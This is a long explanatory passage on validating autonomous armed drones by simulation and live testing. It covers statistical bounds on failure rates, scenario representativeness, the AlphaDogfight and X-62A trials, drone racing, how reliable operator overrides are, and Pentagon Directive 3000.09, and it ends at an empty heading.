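Sixty live flights may take months and cost a great deal, but even if none fails, the drone could still have a failure rate of one flight in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but the flights alone cannot show that. A single failure in n flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, or nearly 8% for 60 flights.

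Only runs in which the failure could have happened count toward the bound. If the drone made a mistake that called for an override in only 60 of the 300,000 runs, and every override worked, the upper bound on the override failure rate is again 5%. Reporting "no override failures in 300,000 runs" would be accurate but very misleading.

The independence of the runs matters just as much. Testers might produce 300,000 runs by repeating each of 300 scenarios 1,000 times with slightly different gusts of wind. If the wind hardly affects the result, they learn little more than they would from 300 runs, and the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.001%. Likewise, twelve operators who each complete 25 trials do not provide 300 independent results, because someone who misunderstands the abort button may get it wrong every time.

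### The limits of counting failures

Very low failure rates would take impractically long to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a level that designers of life-critical systems have aimed for. A system that met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

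Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But when researchers gave 27 versions of a program a million test inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The same doubt applies to the earlier example's assumption that an automatic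 check works independently of the operator.

Modern computing has weakened the part of the argument that concerns the number of test hours. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flights at 100 times normal speed, would cover ten billion hours in about 14 months. Butler and Finelli doubted that real-time software could run much faster than normal, and pointed out that a person or program must also check each output. Where those problems can be solved, the number of hours is no longer the main obstacle, but the tests still cover only the conditions and behavior that the simulator models.

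Later writers reached similar conclusions about testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that statistical tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

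Some parts of an armed drone do not need to meet such a standard. A commander who could accept one wrong attack in 1,000 needs about 3,000 representative trials with no wrong attacks to support that figure, which is feasible in a simulator. The limits Butler and Finelli found matter more for the flight controls of a large drone that spends thousands of hours above towns.

### Do the scenarios represent the field?

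A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of scenarios. A drone that never fails over open desert may often fail in a city. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the rate for driverless cars as the chance of failure in a scenario picked at random from real operation. To calculate it, testers must know how often each kind of scenario occurs, a set of frequencies called the operational profile.

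The difference between the simulator's mix and the real one has a standard measure, the total variation distance. To find it, add up the differences in frequency for all scenarios, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. In this invented example, it is 1%, or 0.01:

| Scene of the attack | Share of simulated runs | Share of real attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 80.0% | 79.4% | −0.6 points |
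| Woodland | 19.9% | 19.5% | −0.4 points |
| Market street | 0.1% | 1.1% | +1.0 point |

If the drone behaves alike in like scenarios, wherever they occur, then:

field failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + total variation distance

Moving from the simulator to the field replaces 1% of the scenarios. In the worst case, the drone never fails in the scenarios removed and always fails in their replacements, so its failure rate rises by one percentage point.

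After 300,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the simulated failure rate is 0.00001. Adding the distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.01001 for the field, about 1,000 times as high. Ten times as many runs would lower the simulated bound to 0.000001 but leave the field bound at about 0.01. With that many runs, the only ways to improve the guarantee are to make the scenarios more realistic or to learn more about how they differ from the field.

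This guarantee is deliberately pessimistic, and testers can often find a tighter bound. In the example, only market streets are more common in the field than in the simulator, by a factor of 11. The failure rate in the field is then at most 11 times the simulated rate, or 0.00011, as long as the simulated streets resemble the real ones. This works only for scenarios that the simulator includes. If it had no market streets, testers would learn nothing about them from 300,000 clean runs, and the bound would have to allow for failure on every market street.

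Testers also have to measure the mix of scenarios in real operations. To show with 95% confidence that scenarios missing from the simulator make up less than 0.001% of those operations, they would need about 300,000 field observations, none of which contains a missing scenario. Unarmed aircraft could record these, which would make the task easier, though still large. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that real data are often sparse, and it treats the real mix as uncertain instead of assuming that a small sample represents it accurately.

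Sorting scenes into a few categories also makes the measured distance too small. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and other factors could easily run to billions or trillions. No one can measure the frequency of each, so testers have to group them. Two street scenes then count as the same even if only one has an awning that hides people from the camera. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) still lists matching the simulated and real distributions as future work for driverless cars, which have far more field data than armed drones.

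In war, the enemy can also deliberately change how often each scenario occurs. If enemy soldiers learn that a drone ignores tractors, they will disguise more launchers as tractors. A force may also find new uses for its own weapons. American crews used the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, designed for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. Scenario frequencies from before such a change are a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

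### Is the fielded version the tested one?

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials, so strictly, every software update restarts the count. A manufacturer that makes five live flights a week and updates the software every Friday never has more than five flights on the current version. Even if all five go well, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 45%.

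That strict reading discards useful evidence when an update changes only the colour of a menu. The autonomy guidebook recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that testers can check small changes quickly and save full tests for the critical parts. This works only if they can prove that the menu cannot affect the abort command. The effects of retraining an image-recognition program are harder to contain, because retraining may change how the program responds to almost any picture.

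Unlike live flights, simulation lets testers rerun all the old scenarios overnight after each update. Before fielding, they can also check that the software on the aircraft is identical, bit for bit, to the version they tested. The settings need the same check, because passing with a 30-second veto window does not show that a drone would pass with a 10-second one.

If a drone keeps learning in service, no simulated test of it can stay valid for long. The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, so its earlier test results no longer describe how it behaves.

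### Do operators behave the same?

In a constructive simulation, the operator is simulated too and behaves as the programmers specified. If the simulated operator looks at every proposed attack and responds in four seconds, the override will seem very reliable. The programmers should instead use the range of real people's response times, including cases where nobody responds.

Tests with real people in a virtual simulation give better evidence, but the participants know they are in a test. They probably expect something to go wrong, and a mistake will not kill anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, ten were wrong and the operator stopped six. If the same operator stopped 95% of wrong attacks in the simulator, the test would predict one unintended engagement for every 2,000 proposed attacks, but eight would occur in the field.

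To support this premise, testers can recruit ordinary crews instead of the manufacturer's pilots, have them work shifts of normal length, and insert rare faults without warning. The simulation should reproduce all the side effects of each fault, which Boeing's tests did not do. Testers can then insert some of the same faults in live exercises, with harmless weapons, and compare how many the crews catch in each setting. Even if the results match closely, neither test reproduces the fear and exhaustion of combat.

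### What simulation does well

Simulation lets testers study hazards that are too dangerous or too rare to test live, such as an engine failure during a dive towards a crowded street. It also lets them repeat a test with only one condition changed. For example, they can run the same attack with a link delay of one second and then of two, and know that the delay caused any difference in the result.

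Simulators are especially good at finding failures. A clean record is evidence that the drone works only if all six premises hold, but one bad run can reveal a real fault even in a crude simulator. Engineers can then try to reproduce the fault with real hardware or on a range, and may find that the simulator was wrong.

The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues mention a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of bugs were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents as many failures as fixing 1,000 of these rare ones. Searching for difficult scenarios can find many rare bugs, while ordinary operation tends to reveal the common ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

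Simulation also helps testers choose their live flights. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap, simple runs and dropping conditions in which the drone always succeeds or always fails. Suppose these runs show that aborts always work if the problem appears more than 600 metres from the target, and never work within 160 metres. The testers can then use their 60 live flights between those distances, where they will learn the most. The results will show whether the simulator puts the boundary between success and failure in the right place, but they will not give a failure rate for normal use, because the testers chose hard cases.

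If live results disagree with the simulator, the guidebook advises finding and correcting the flaw in the model, then repeating the earlier runs. It says simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

### How to validate the simulator

The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook recommends nine steps, which it takes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. For a simulator of a munition's abort system, they might look like this:

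1. State the intended use: to estimate how often an abort disarms the munition in time.
2. Choose what to measure, such as the time from pressing the button to a sensor confirming that the weapon is disarmed.
3. List what could affect it, including distance, terrain, jamming and the operator's workload.
4. Decide how far the simulator may differ from reality, for example by half a second.
5. Work out how much data it will take to detect a larger difference.
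6. Run the simulator, test live, correct the simulator and repeat.
7. Verify that the finished software matches its design.
8. Compare its results with live data.
9. Decide whether it is acceptable for the intended use.

The order matters. Testers who set the permitted difference after seeing the results may be tempted to choose one that the simulator meets.

Live data are the best standard of comparison. Without them, testers can compare the simulator with another model or with experts' opinions, which the guidebook ranks as less authoritative. The autonomy guidebook also prefers government-owned simulators, because a developer has an interest in the result. These are recommendations, and the simulation guidebook states that it does not prescribe any method. According to the AI guidebook, the armed services had not yet published procedures for validating machine-learning models themselves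 as of February 2025.

The simulation guidebook distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from chance, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information. More runs reduce only the first. If nobody knows how powerful the enemy's jammers are, a million runs with a guessed value will give a precise answer that may be wrong. Testers can try a range of values and report how much the result changes, but only new information about the jammers can resolve the uncertainty.

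A footnote in the Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives the firmest limit on what simulated tests can establish. Statistical methods can help when live tests cover a small part of what the simulator covers. But they cannot validate the simulator for conditions where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, so that a small change in conditions could change its behaviour greatly. Attacks by an armed drone among bystanders under heavy jamming probably fall into this category, since no test range can reproduce them fully.

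## Where simulated and field results differ

In August 2020, a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. Three years later, software from the follow-on programme flew a real jet in practice fights against a crewed F-16. Both jets had pilots aboard, but the US Air Force wants the technology for unmanned aircraft. The two sets of trials show some of the differences between simulated and real flight.

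### A perfect record in the simulator

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight contest to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how they organised it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams entered agents, programs that fly the aircraft by themselves. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual-reality headset and used the call sign Banger. The agent won the first four fights quickly, with accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft passed each other.

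Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who designed the runner-up, explain what made such accuracy possible in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor noise. An aircraft lost health, without any bullets being fired, whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of its opponent and inside a cone two degrees wide. At 1,000 feet that cone is about 35 feet (11 metres) across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

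Winning therefore depended on pointing the nose precisely at a target whose exact position the agents always knew. A real sensor might report the position a tenth of a second late. A target crossing at 250 metres per second moves 25 metres in that time, more than twice the width of the cone. The agents had no reason to learn to allow for such errors.

Defense News (2024) also reports that the simulated agents had not yet been trained in safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Banger, the human pilot, used ordinary F-16 manoeuvres, which pilots practise in aircraft that can break or collide. Part of the agent's advantage may have come from taking risks that he had spent years learning to avoid.

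DeMay and colleagues conclude that the best agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Nobody supervised the agents during the fights, so the 5–0 score isn't evidence about human override.

### What changed in the air

DARPA had planned to try the software on small drones next, but it skipped that stage and in December 2022 put several companies' agents into the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The agents flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, says the team found no major issues but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which the announcement does not describe.

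Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes one difference, in which pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. Engineers retrained it with the pilots' rule of thumb, which ties closing speed to distance. The company claims, without giving figures, that precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI had set thresholds for live flight, such as winning more than 90% of the matches in which the agent started on the attack. The agent had presumably met these thresholds, but pilots still found its flying hard to work with because the thresholds did not cover everything they cared about.

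Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Even if the system had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 13% on the failure rate.

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the X-62A team could update an agent and fly it again within hours, because the aircraft has a safety system that trips if something goes wrong. Such fast updates let engineers quickly fix differences between the simulator and real flight, but they gain little evidence about any one version of the agent.

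In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of the other jet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the combined closing speed, the two aircraft would have closed the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

The two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems, switched between agents and could disconnect the AI, but according to Defense News they never had to take over. That is encouraging evidence about how the agents flew, but it provides almost no evidence about the override, because the flights did not show how soon the pilots would have noticed a dangerous manoeuvre or whether they would have acted in time. With another jet a second away, they would probably have been too late. Limits set beforehand mattered more. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten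 times the floor in the simulated contest, and a separation of at least 1,000 feet.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Hefron called the outcome of the flight tests classified. In Breaking Defense, he argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests accomplished. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Without the number of fights and their starting positions, nobody outside the programme can compare the flight-test results with the 5–0 result.

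The live flights were also partly simulated. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) points out that the agent received its information about the opponent from the opponent itself. The agent therefore still had most of the perfect information that DeMay and colleagues had called unrealistic, even when it flew a real aircraft.

| | AlphaDogfight, 2020 | X-62A against an F-16, 2023 | Real combat |
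|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Exact data on the opponent | Data supplied by the opponent | Radar and cameras, with gaps and false alarms |
| Aerodynamics | A computer model of an F-16 | A real aircraft | A real aircraft, possibly damaged |
| Weapon | A cone in front of the nose | Simulated | Real |
| Adversary | One pilot in a headset | One pilot who followed safety rules | Several, who hide and deceive |
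| Way to stop the AI | None needed | A switch in the cockpit | For a drone, usually a radio link |

### Sensing and aerodynamics in drone racing

Drone racing gives a clearer view of these causes because the researchers publish their methods and results in detail. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe Swift, a quadcopter that flies itself through a course of square gates. They first trained its controller in a simulator, which took 50 minutes, and then corrected the simulator with measurements from real flights:

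1. The drone flew the course three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while cameras around the track recorded its true position.
2. The researchers compared the true position with the drone's own estimate, which gave them the sensing error.
3. They compared its real acceleration with the simulator's prediction, which gave them the error in the flight model.
4. They added both errors to the simulator and trained the controller further.

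Sensing errors were partly random, so the simulator had to produce a different plausible error on each run. Errors in the flight model were mostly repeatable, so the researchers could estimate them from similar moments in the recorded flights. They then tested three other approaches in simulations with realistic sensing or aerodynamics. None completed a lap, although all three had worked under ideal conditions.

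Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Fifty seconds of data were enough to correct the simulation because the real races took place on the course where the data were collected. The correction is specific to the drone, sensors and track, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the system fail.

The organisers of a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi made this method impossible by supplying the drones and banning outside tracking systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning team, from Delft, trained its controllers on thousands of simulated drones instead of measuring the real one precisely. The simulated drones varied in properties such as drag and motor response by up to about 50%, so a controller that could fly all of them was likely to cope with the real one.

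The simulator predicted lap times well but was poor at predicting crash rates, which matter for safety. Lap times depend mainly on how the drone moves, which the simulator modelled. Some real crashes happened because the drone misjudged its position from the camera image, and the simulator did not model those errors accurately.

Comparing overall success rates would have hidden the different causes of failure in simulation and in the field. Every controller finished about 90% of its simulated runs, and the most reliable one completed 88.4% of its 43 real flights. Most of the real mishaps came from hardware or from work still in development, while the simulated failures came from deliberate changes to the drone's physical properties.

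In the knockout races, Bahnam and colleagues' drone beat three human world champions, but none of them recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final neither side did. The drone was still clearly faster, with a best knockout time of 16.59 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the best human time in any heat.

*SkyDreamer* (2025) lists three other systems that flew real drones using images a computer generated from the drones' tracked positions. Like the X-62A, they tested real aerodynamics with artificial sensing. Success in such a test shows that the controller can handle the aircraft, but not whether it would recognise a gate through a blurred lens.

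Drone racing also provides evidence about reaction speed. Kendall argued that a human who tries to intervene in air combat will lose, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. Swift is therefore five or six times as fast, a large advantage but much smaller than the hundred-thousand-fold one that Kendall's figures imply. A chip may compute in a microsecond, but the aircraft also needs time to capture and interpret an image.

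### Communications and the adversary

These trials provide much less evidence about communications. Swift and the Delft drone did all their computing on board, and the X-62A's supervisors sat in its cockpit. None of the trials required a distant operator to stop the aircraft over a jammed or delayed link, which is the situation that matters most for an armed drone.

Poor links also affect how quickly engineers can correct a fault. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining AI assume a constant, fast connection, which the Air Force will not have in most operations. The X-62A team could change an agent between flights at a well-equipped base, but a unit at a remote airstrip might have to keep flying a version with a known fault.

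Navigation can also be less accurate in the field than in simulation. Search cites drift of 0.8 nautical miles per hour or worse for an aircraft that loses satellite signals and must rely on its motion sensors. After 20 minutes, its estimated position could be wrong by about 500 metres. If a simulator always supplies the true position, its results will not show whether the aircraft would notice that it had left the approved area.

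The adversary is the hardest thing to reproduce. Swift did not detect its opponents, and four of its ten losses came from colliding with one. The Delft drone, which had no collision avoidance, finished third when four drones raced together. Racing opponents move fairly predictably because they want to reach the next gate, whereas an enemy pilot would try to do whatever the software handles worst.

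Banger's last fight suggests that people may adapt quickly. After four fast defeats, he used sharp manoeuvres out of the plane of the fight, survived the early passes and lasted longer before losing. This was one pilot in one contest, and the agent still won, but it suggests that a score from a few fights may overstate how good the software is when its opponents have not yet studied it.

A live test is not always closer to combat than a simulation. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt, Guertin and Robert) describes a simulator for the F-35 fighter that covers fights too dangerous or expensive to stage on a range. A live test against a single cooperative F-16 in clear air may resemble war less than a simulation with many hostile aircraft and missiles. But the F-35 simulator also shows how hard it is to build a simulation that decision-makers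 can trust. Research on learning agents still has far to go. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) finds that work on longer-range air combat mostly covers one-against-one fights.

### Combat drones since 2025

The Air Force has moved its tests from the one-off X-62A to ordinary F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of these jets in Florida. The kit connects to the jet's sensors as well as its flight controls, so later tests could do without artificially supplied data about the opponent. Pilots remain aboard and can take control with a switch. DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about how such AI would perform in the confusion of real war.

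The Air Force is also testing two designs for unmanned jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that their makers began flight tests differently. General Atomics first had people fly its YFQ-42A remotely, in August 2025, and said this gave better data and reduced risk. Anduril said its YFQ-44A would take off, fly a planned route and land by itself from the first flight, with people watching from the ground. That flight took place at the end of October.

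Both statements come from companies competing for the same orders. General Atomics' approach makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. If an aircraft wobbles while a remote pilot is flying it, engineers can rule out the autonomy software and look at the airframe, the link or the pilot. Anduril's approach, in which the aircraft flies itself, produces evidence about that software sooner, although a planned route in a controlled area tests only a small part of what the software will have to do.

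Other trials use an existing drone as a stand-in. On 10 September 2026, the Navy used an MQ-20 Avenger to test a system that translates human mission plans into instructions for autonomous aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*, reports that the system carried a plan, with its authorities and limits, through to a flight. The Navy released no error rates. A test with a stand-in can show that the instructions reach an aircraft in a usable form, but a drone with different sensors might carry them out differently.

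Press reports in November 2025 described crashes of Anduril's Altius drone in Air Force tests in Florida. The company replied that failures are a normal part of development, which is fair, since tests are meant to find faults. To judge the simulator from these crashes, outsiders would need to know how many flights went well, what caused each crash and whether the simulator had predicted it. The public accounts of the X-62A lack the same information. They describe milestones but don't list faults and outcomes as the racing papers do.

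### The operator in the simulator

Swift's designers could correct their simulator with 50 seconds of flight because a drone produces data quickly. Those flights gave them 800 to 1,000 measurements of its motion. An operator produces one useful observation each time the software proposes a wrong attack. If ten of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, as in the earlier example, collecting 800 observations would take 80,000 proposals. Also, no instrument records what an operator is thinking the way cameras record a drone's position.

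DARPA has tried to get closer to field conditions. Its 2023 announcement describes jet trainers with cockpit sensors that measured pilots' physical responses, to help judge whether they trusted an AI to fight while they did other work. DARPA also held trials in simulators and planned more in the X-62A. The announcement gives no results, and measuring a pilot's trust in an AI is different from measuring whether the pilot stops it at the right moment.

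The size of the gap for operators is therefore unknown, but its direction is easier to estimate. The table covers the override rate, meaning the share of wrong attacks that operators stop.

| How a simulator study differs | Likely error in the measured override rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can die | Could be too high or too low | Very little |
| Failures are frequent and expected | Too high | Fairly good, from laboratories |
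| Sessions are short | Usually too high | Moderate |
| Participants are often civilians | Probably too low | One useful comparison |
| The adversary does not learn | Too high | Mostly reasoning |

**No lives are at risk in a simulator.** An unnecessary veto there harms no one. In combat, it may leave a launcher free to fire at the operator's own side, and fear of that could make operators slower to veto. But the fear of killing a family could also make them check more carefully than they would in a study. The first effect is probably stronger for a crew under attack, and the second for one watching a distant target with time to spare. Holbrook's experiment cannot show which effect is stronger, because its participants only had to imagine the children at risk.

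**Failures are frequent and expected in simulated tests.** Researchers include many failures so that participants meet enough of them to measure. Visual search experiments have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Simulated and field results would differ even if operators reasoned perfectly. Suppose an operator sees a trailer behind a supposed launcher, and such oddities are five times as common in wrong attacks as in right ones. If half the attacks in a simulator are wrong, this one has an 83% chance of being wrong. If one attack in 100 is wrong in the field, the chance is less than 5%. A sensible operator might veto the attack in the simulator and allow it in the field on the same evidence.

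**Sessions are short.** Most studies end before boredom and fatigue become serious. Attention declined during Cummings and Mastracchio's four-hour experiment, and a real shift may last longer and be followed by another the next day. Short sessions can also lower the measured override rate, because someone who has used a console for only 15 minutes may fumble the abort control. Experienced crews avoid that problem, so short sessions are more likely to overstate their override rate.

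**Participants are often civilians.** West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public, which suggests that civilian samples make operators look worse than they are. However, cadets in a classroom have no commander urging them to fire, and both Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In Jiang's experiment, novices intervened earlier than experts, often to no benefit, so civilians might stop more attacks than trained operators would, whether or not the attacks were mistaken.

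Test pilots are unrepresentative in the other direction, because they would probably do better than a drone crew in its fifth month of night shifts. The pilots in the X-62A were highly trained, knew what each flight was testing and had little to do except watch the AI.

**The simulated adversary does not learn.** Simulated decoys stay the same unless someone redesigns them, so participants get better at spotting them. A real enemy can observe which targets operators approve and build decoys that fool the person as well as the software. The override rate could therefore rise during a study while it falls in the field. No experiment described here has tested operators against an enemy that learns from their overrides.

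Three of the five differences raise the measured rate, at least for trained crews, so a simulator result is more likely to overestimate field performance than to underestimate it. Nobody has good enough data to calculate a correction factor, and subtracting a fixed percentage would give a false impression of precision.

### Why a lethal decision cannot be staged

A more realistic simulator would not solve the first problem in the table. Research ethics generally requires that volunteers know what they are agreeing to, and an operator who knows that the missile is simulated is not deciding whether somebody dies. To make the decision feel lethal, researchers would have to deceive the operator or put somebody in real danger.

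In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, a scientist told volunteers to keep giving another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. The "victim" was an actor who received no shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest level. The result is relevant to overrides because the volunteers could have stopped at any time and many did not. The experiment would have revealed little about them if they had known about the actor. Many were badly distressed, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve the same procedure today. The deception was also only partly effective, because some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real.

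If commanders secretly staged a strike on a bus to test a serving crew, crews would hear about it afterwards. The next time they saw a bus near a target, some might assume it was another test and hesitate in a real emergency.

Volunteers in a simulated test can agree in advance that faults will occur at unannounced times. This keeps them unsure whether the machine is working properly, but they still know that nobody will die.

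### Partial substitutes

Tests with **inert weapons** use real equipment. A crew can guide a munition without a warhead towards a target on a range while testers move a dummy vehicle next to the target. The testers can then measure how long the munition takes to turn away after the vehicle appears, including every delay in the camera, the link and the crew's response.

Crews know that range staff have cleared the area, so they can infer that any vehicle that appears is part of the test. Testers can make it less obvious which vehicles matter by having harmless ones cross the video throughout the day. Most vehicles would then need no response, and the crew would have to decide which ones did.

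Exercises can add fatigue, pressure from commanders and an opposing team that changes its tactics. They can also keep faults rare, but then they yield few observations. If ten crews each review 100 proposed attacks and one in 100 is wrong, the exercise tests the override only ten times. Safety rules also restrict the opposing team, as they did the F-16 that flew against the X-62A.

**Incident records** are the only one of the three to include real lethal decisions. Their main weakness is that they may omit wrong strikes that operators prevented, whereas a wrong strike that happens usually leads to an inquiry. If operators stop six of ten wrong attacks and nobody records those six, investigators see only the four that went ahead.

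The National Academies describe driverless cars that save data when the driver's decision differs from the software's. An armed drone could likewise record every veto, along with the video and the basis for the software's decision, so that reviewers could later work out whether the veto was right. Commanders could then compare the number of successful overrides with the number of accidents.

A record of disagreements between the operator and the software would still miss the cases in which both made the same mistake. In the example of 1,000 proposed attacks, the operator vetoes 56 and allows 944. Four of those allowed are wrong, or one in 236, so reviewers would have to check hundreds at random to find a few. They would also need evidence of what each target really was, and the strike may have destroyed that evidence.

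## The evidence required before an armed system is fielded

Before a military can use an armed drone, officials must decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, to a standard that depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. It sets no pass mark, and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for developing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

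### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The directive requires a weapon to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test with a fixed set of decoys cannot show this. Suppose testers put out 100 decoys, ten each of ten designs, and the drone attacks every decoy of one design and none of the others, or 10% of the total. If the opposing team studies the result and builds 100 decoys of that design for the next round, the drone attacks all of them. The test therefore needs at least two rounds and should be judged by the later score.

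Testing also continues after the initial operational test, the main trial under realistic conditions. Any later change to the weapon needs new tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes a weapon by its operating states, such as searching, holding and attacking, and a table of which state can follow which. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may mean repeating the operational test for the whole weapon. Changes to the table matter because an update could take the operator out of the sequence without adding a new state, for example by letting a drone go straight from "link lost" to "attacking".

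Another requirement is that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour discovered in use. This is sensible, but it is in tension with the rule on retesting, because a fix made overnight leaves little time for new tests.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

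The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. By the second review, the developer must have shown that the weapon, its interface and its crew training allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone must also be monitoring for changes that could make the weapon fail, whether in the environment, the data or the way troops use it.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode from this review, along with the operator-supervised defensive systems described earlier. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer aimed at a radar. It still requires testing for all of these weapons, however the department buys them.

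The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, and it must document that intention. This matters for a drone like Anduril's Altius, whose category depends on the crew's procedure. The directive forbids commanders from using an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but the weapon's software may not enforce that limit.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change "substantially", a word the directive does not define. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, though a force with an urgent need will probably test less.

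### The legal limit on simulation

Congress separately bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing (section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, formerly section 2399). Title 10 defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count.

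A manufacturer with 300,000 clean simulated runs and no field test would therefore fail to meet the requirement, however good the simulator. But the statute bars only assessments that rely *exclusively* on simulation. It sets no minimum number of live flights, so a very large simulation and a small field trial might satisfy the wording. It also controls full production rather than first use and applies only to the largest programmes, so a cheap loitering munition bought in small batches may never reach the threshold.

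The directive fills part of this gap, because its definition of fielding includes prototypes that troops use in operations. However, the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

### The update ordered in June

The Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting this directive. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered the military to speed up its use of AI. No new version was publicly known by early December, three months after the memorandum's deadline.

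Work on a new drone command has moved faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would combine the military's scattered drone programmes and start operating by October 2027. If it succeeds, officials will have many more armed systems to review, possibly under rules that nobody has yet published.

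### The Anthropic dispute and the bills in Congress

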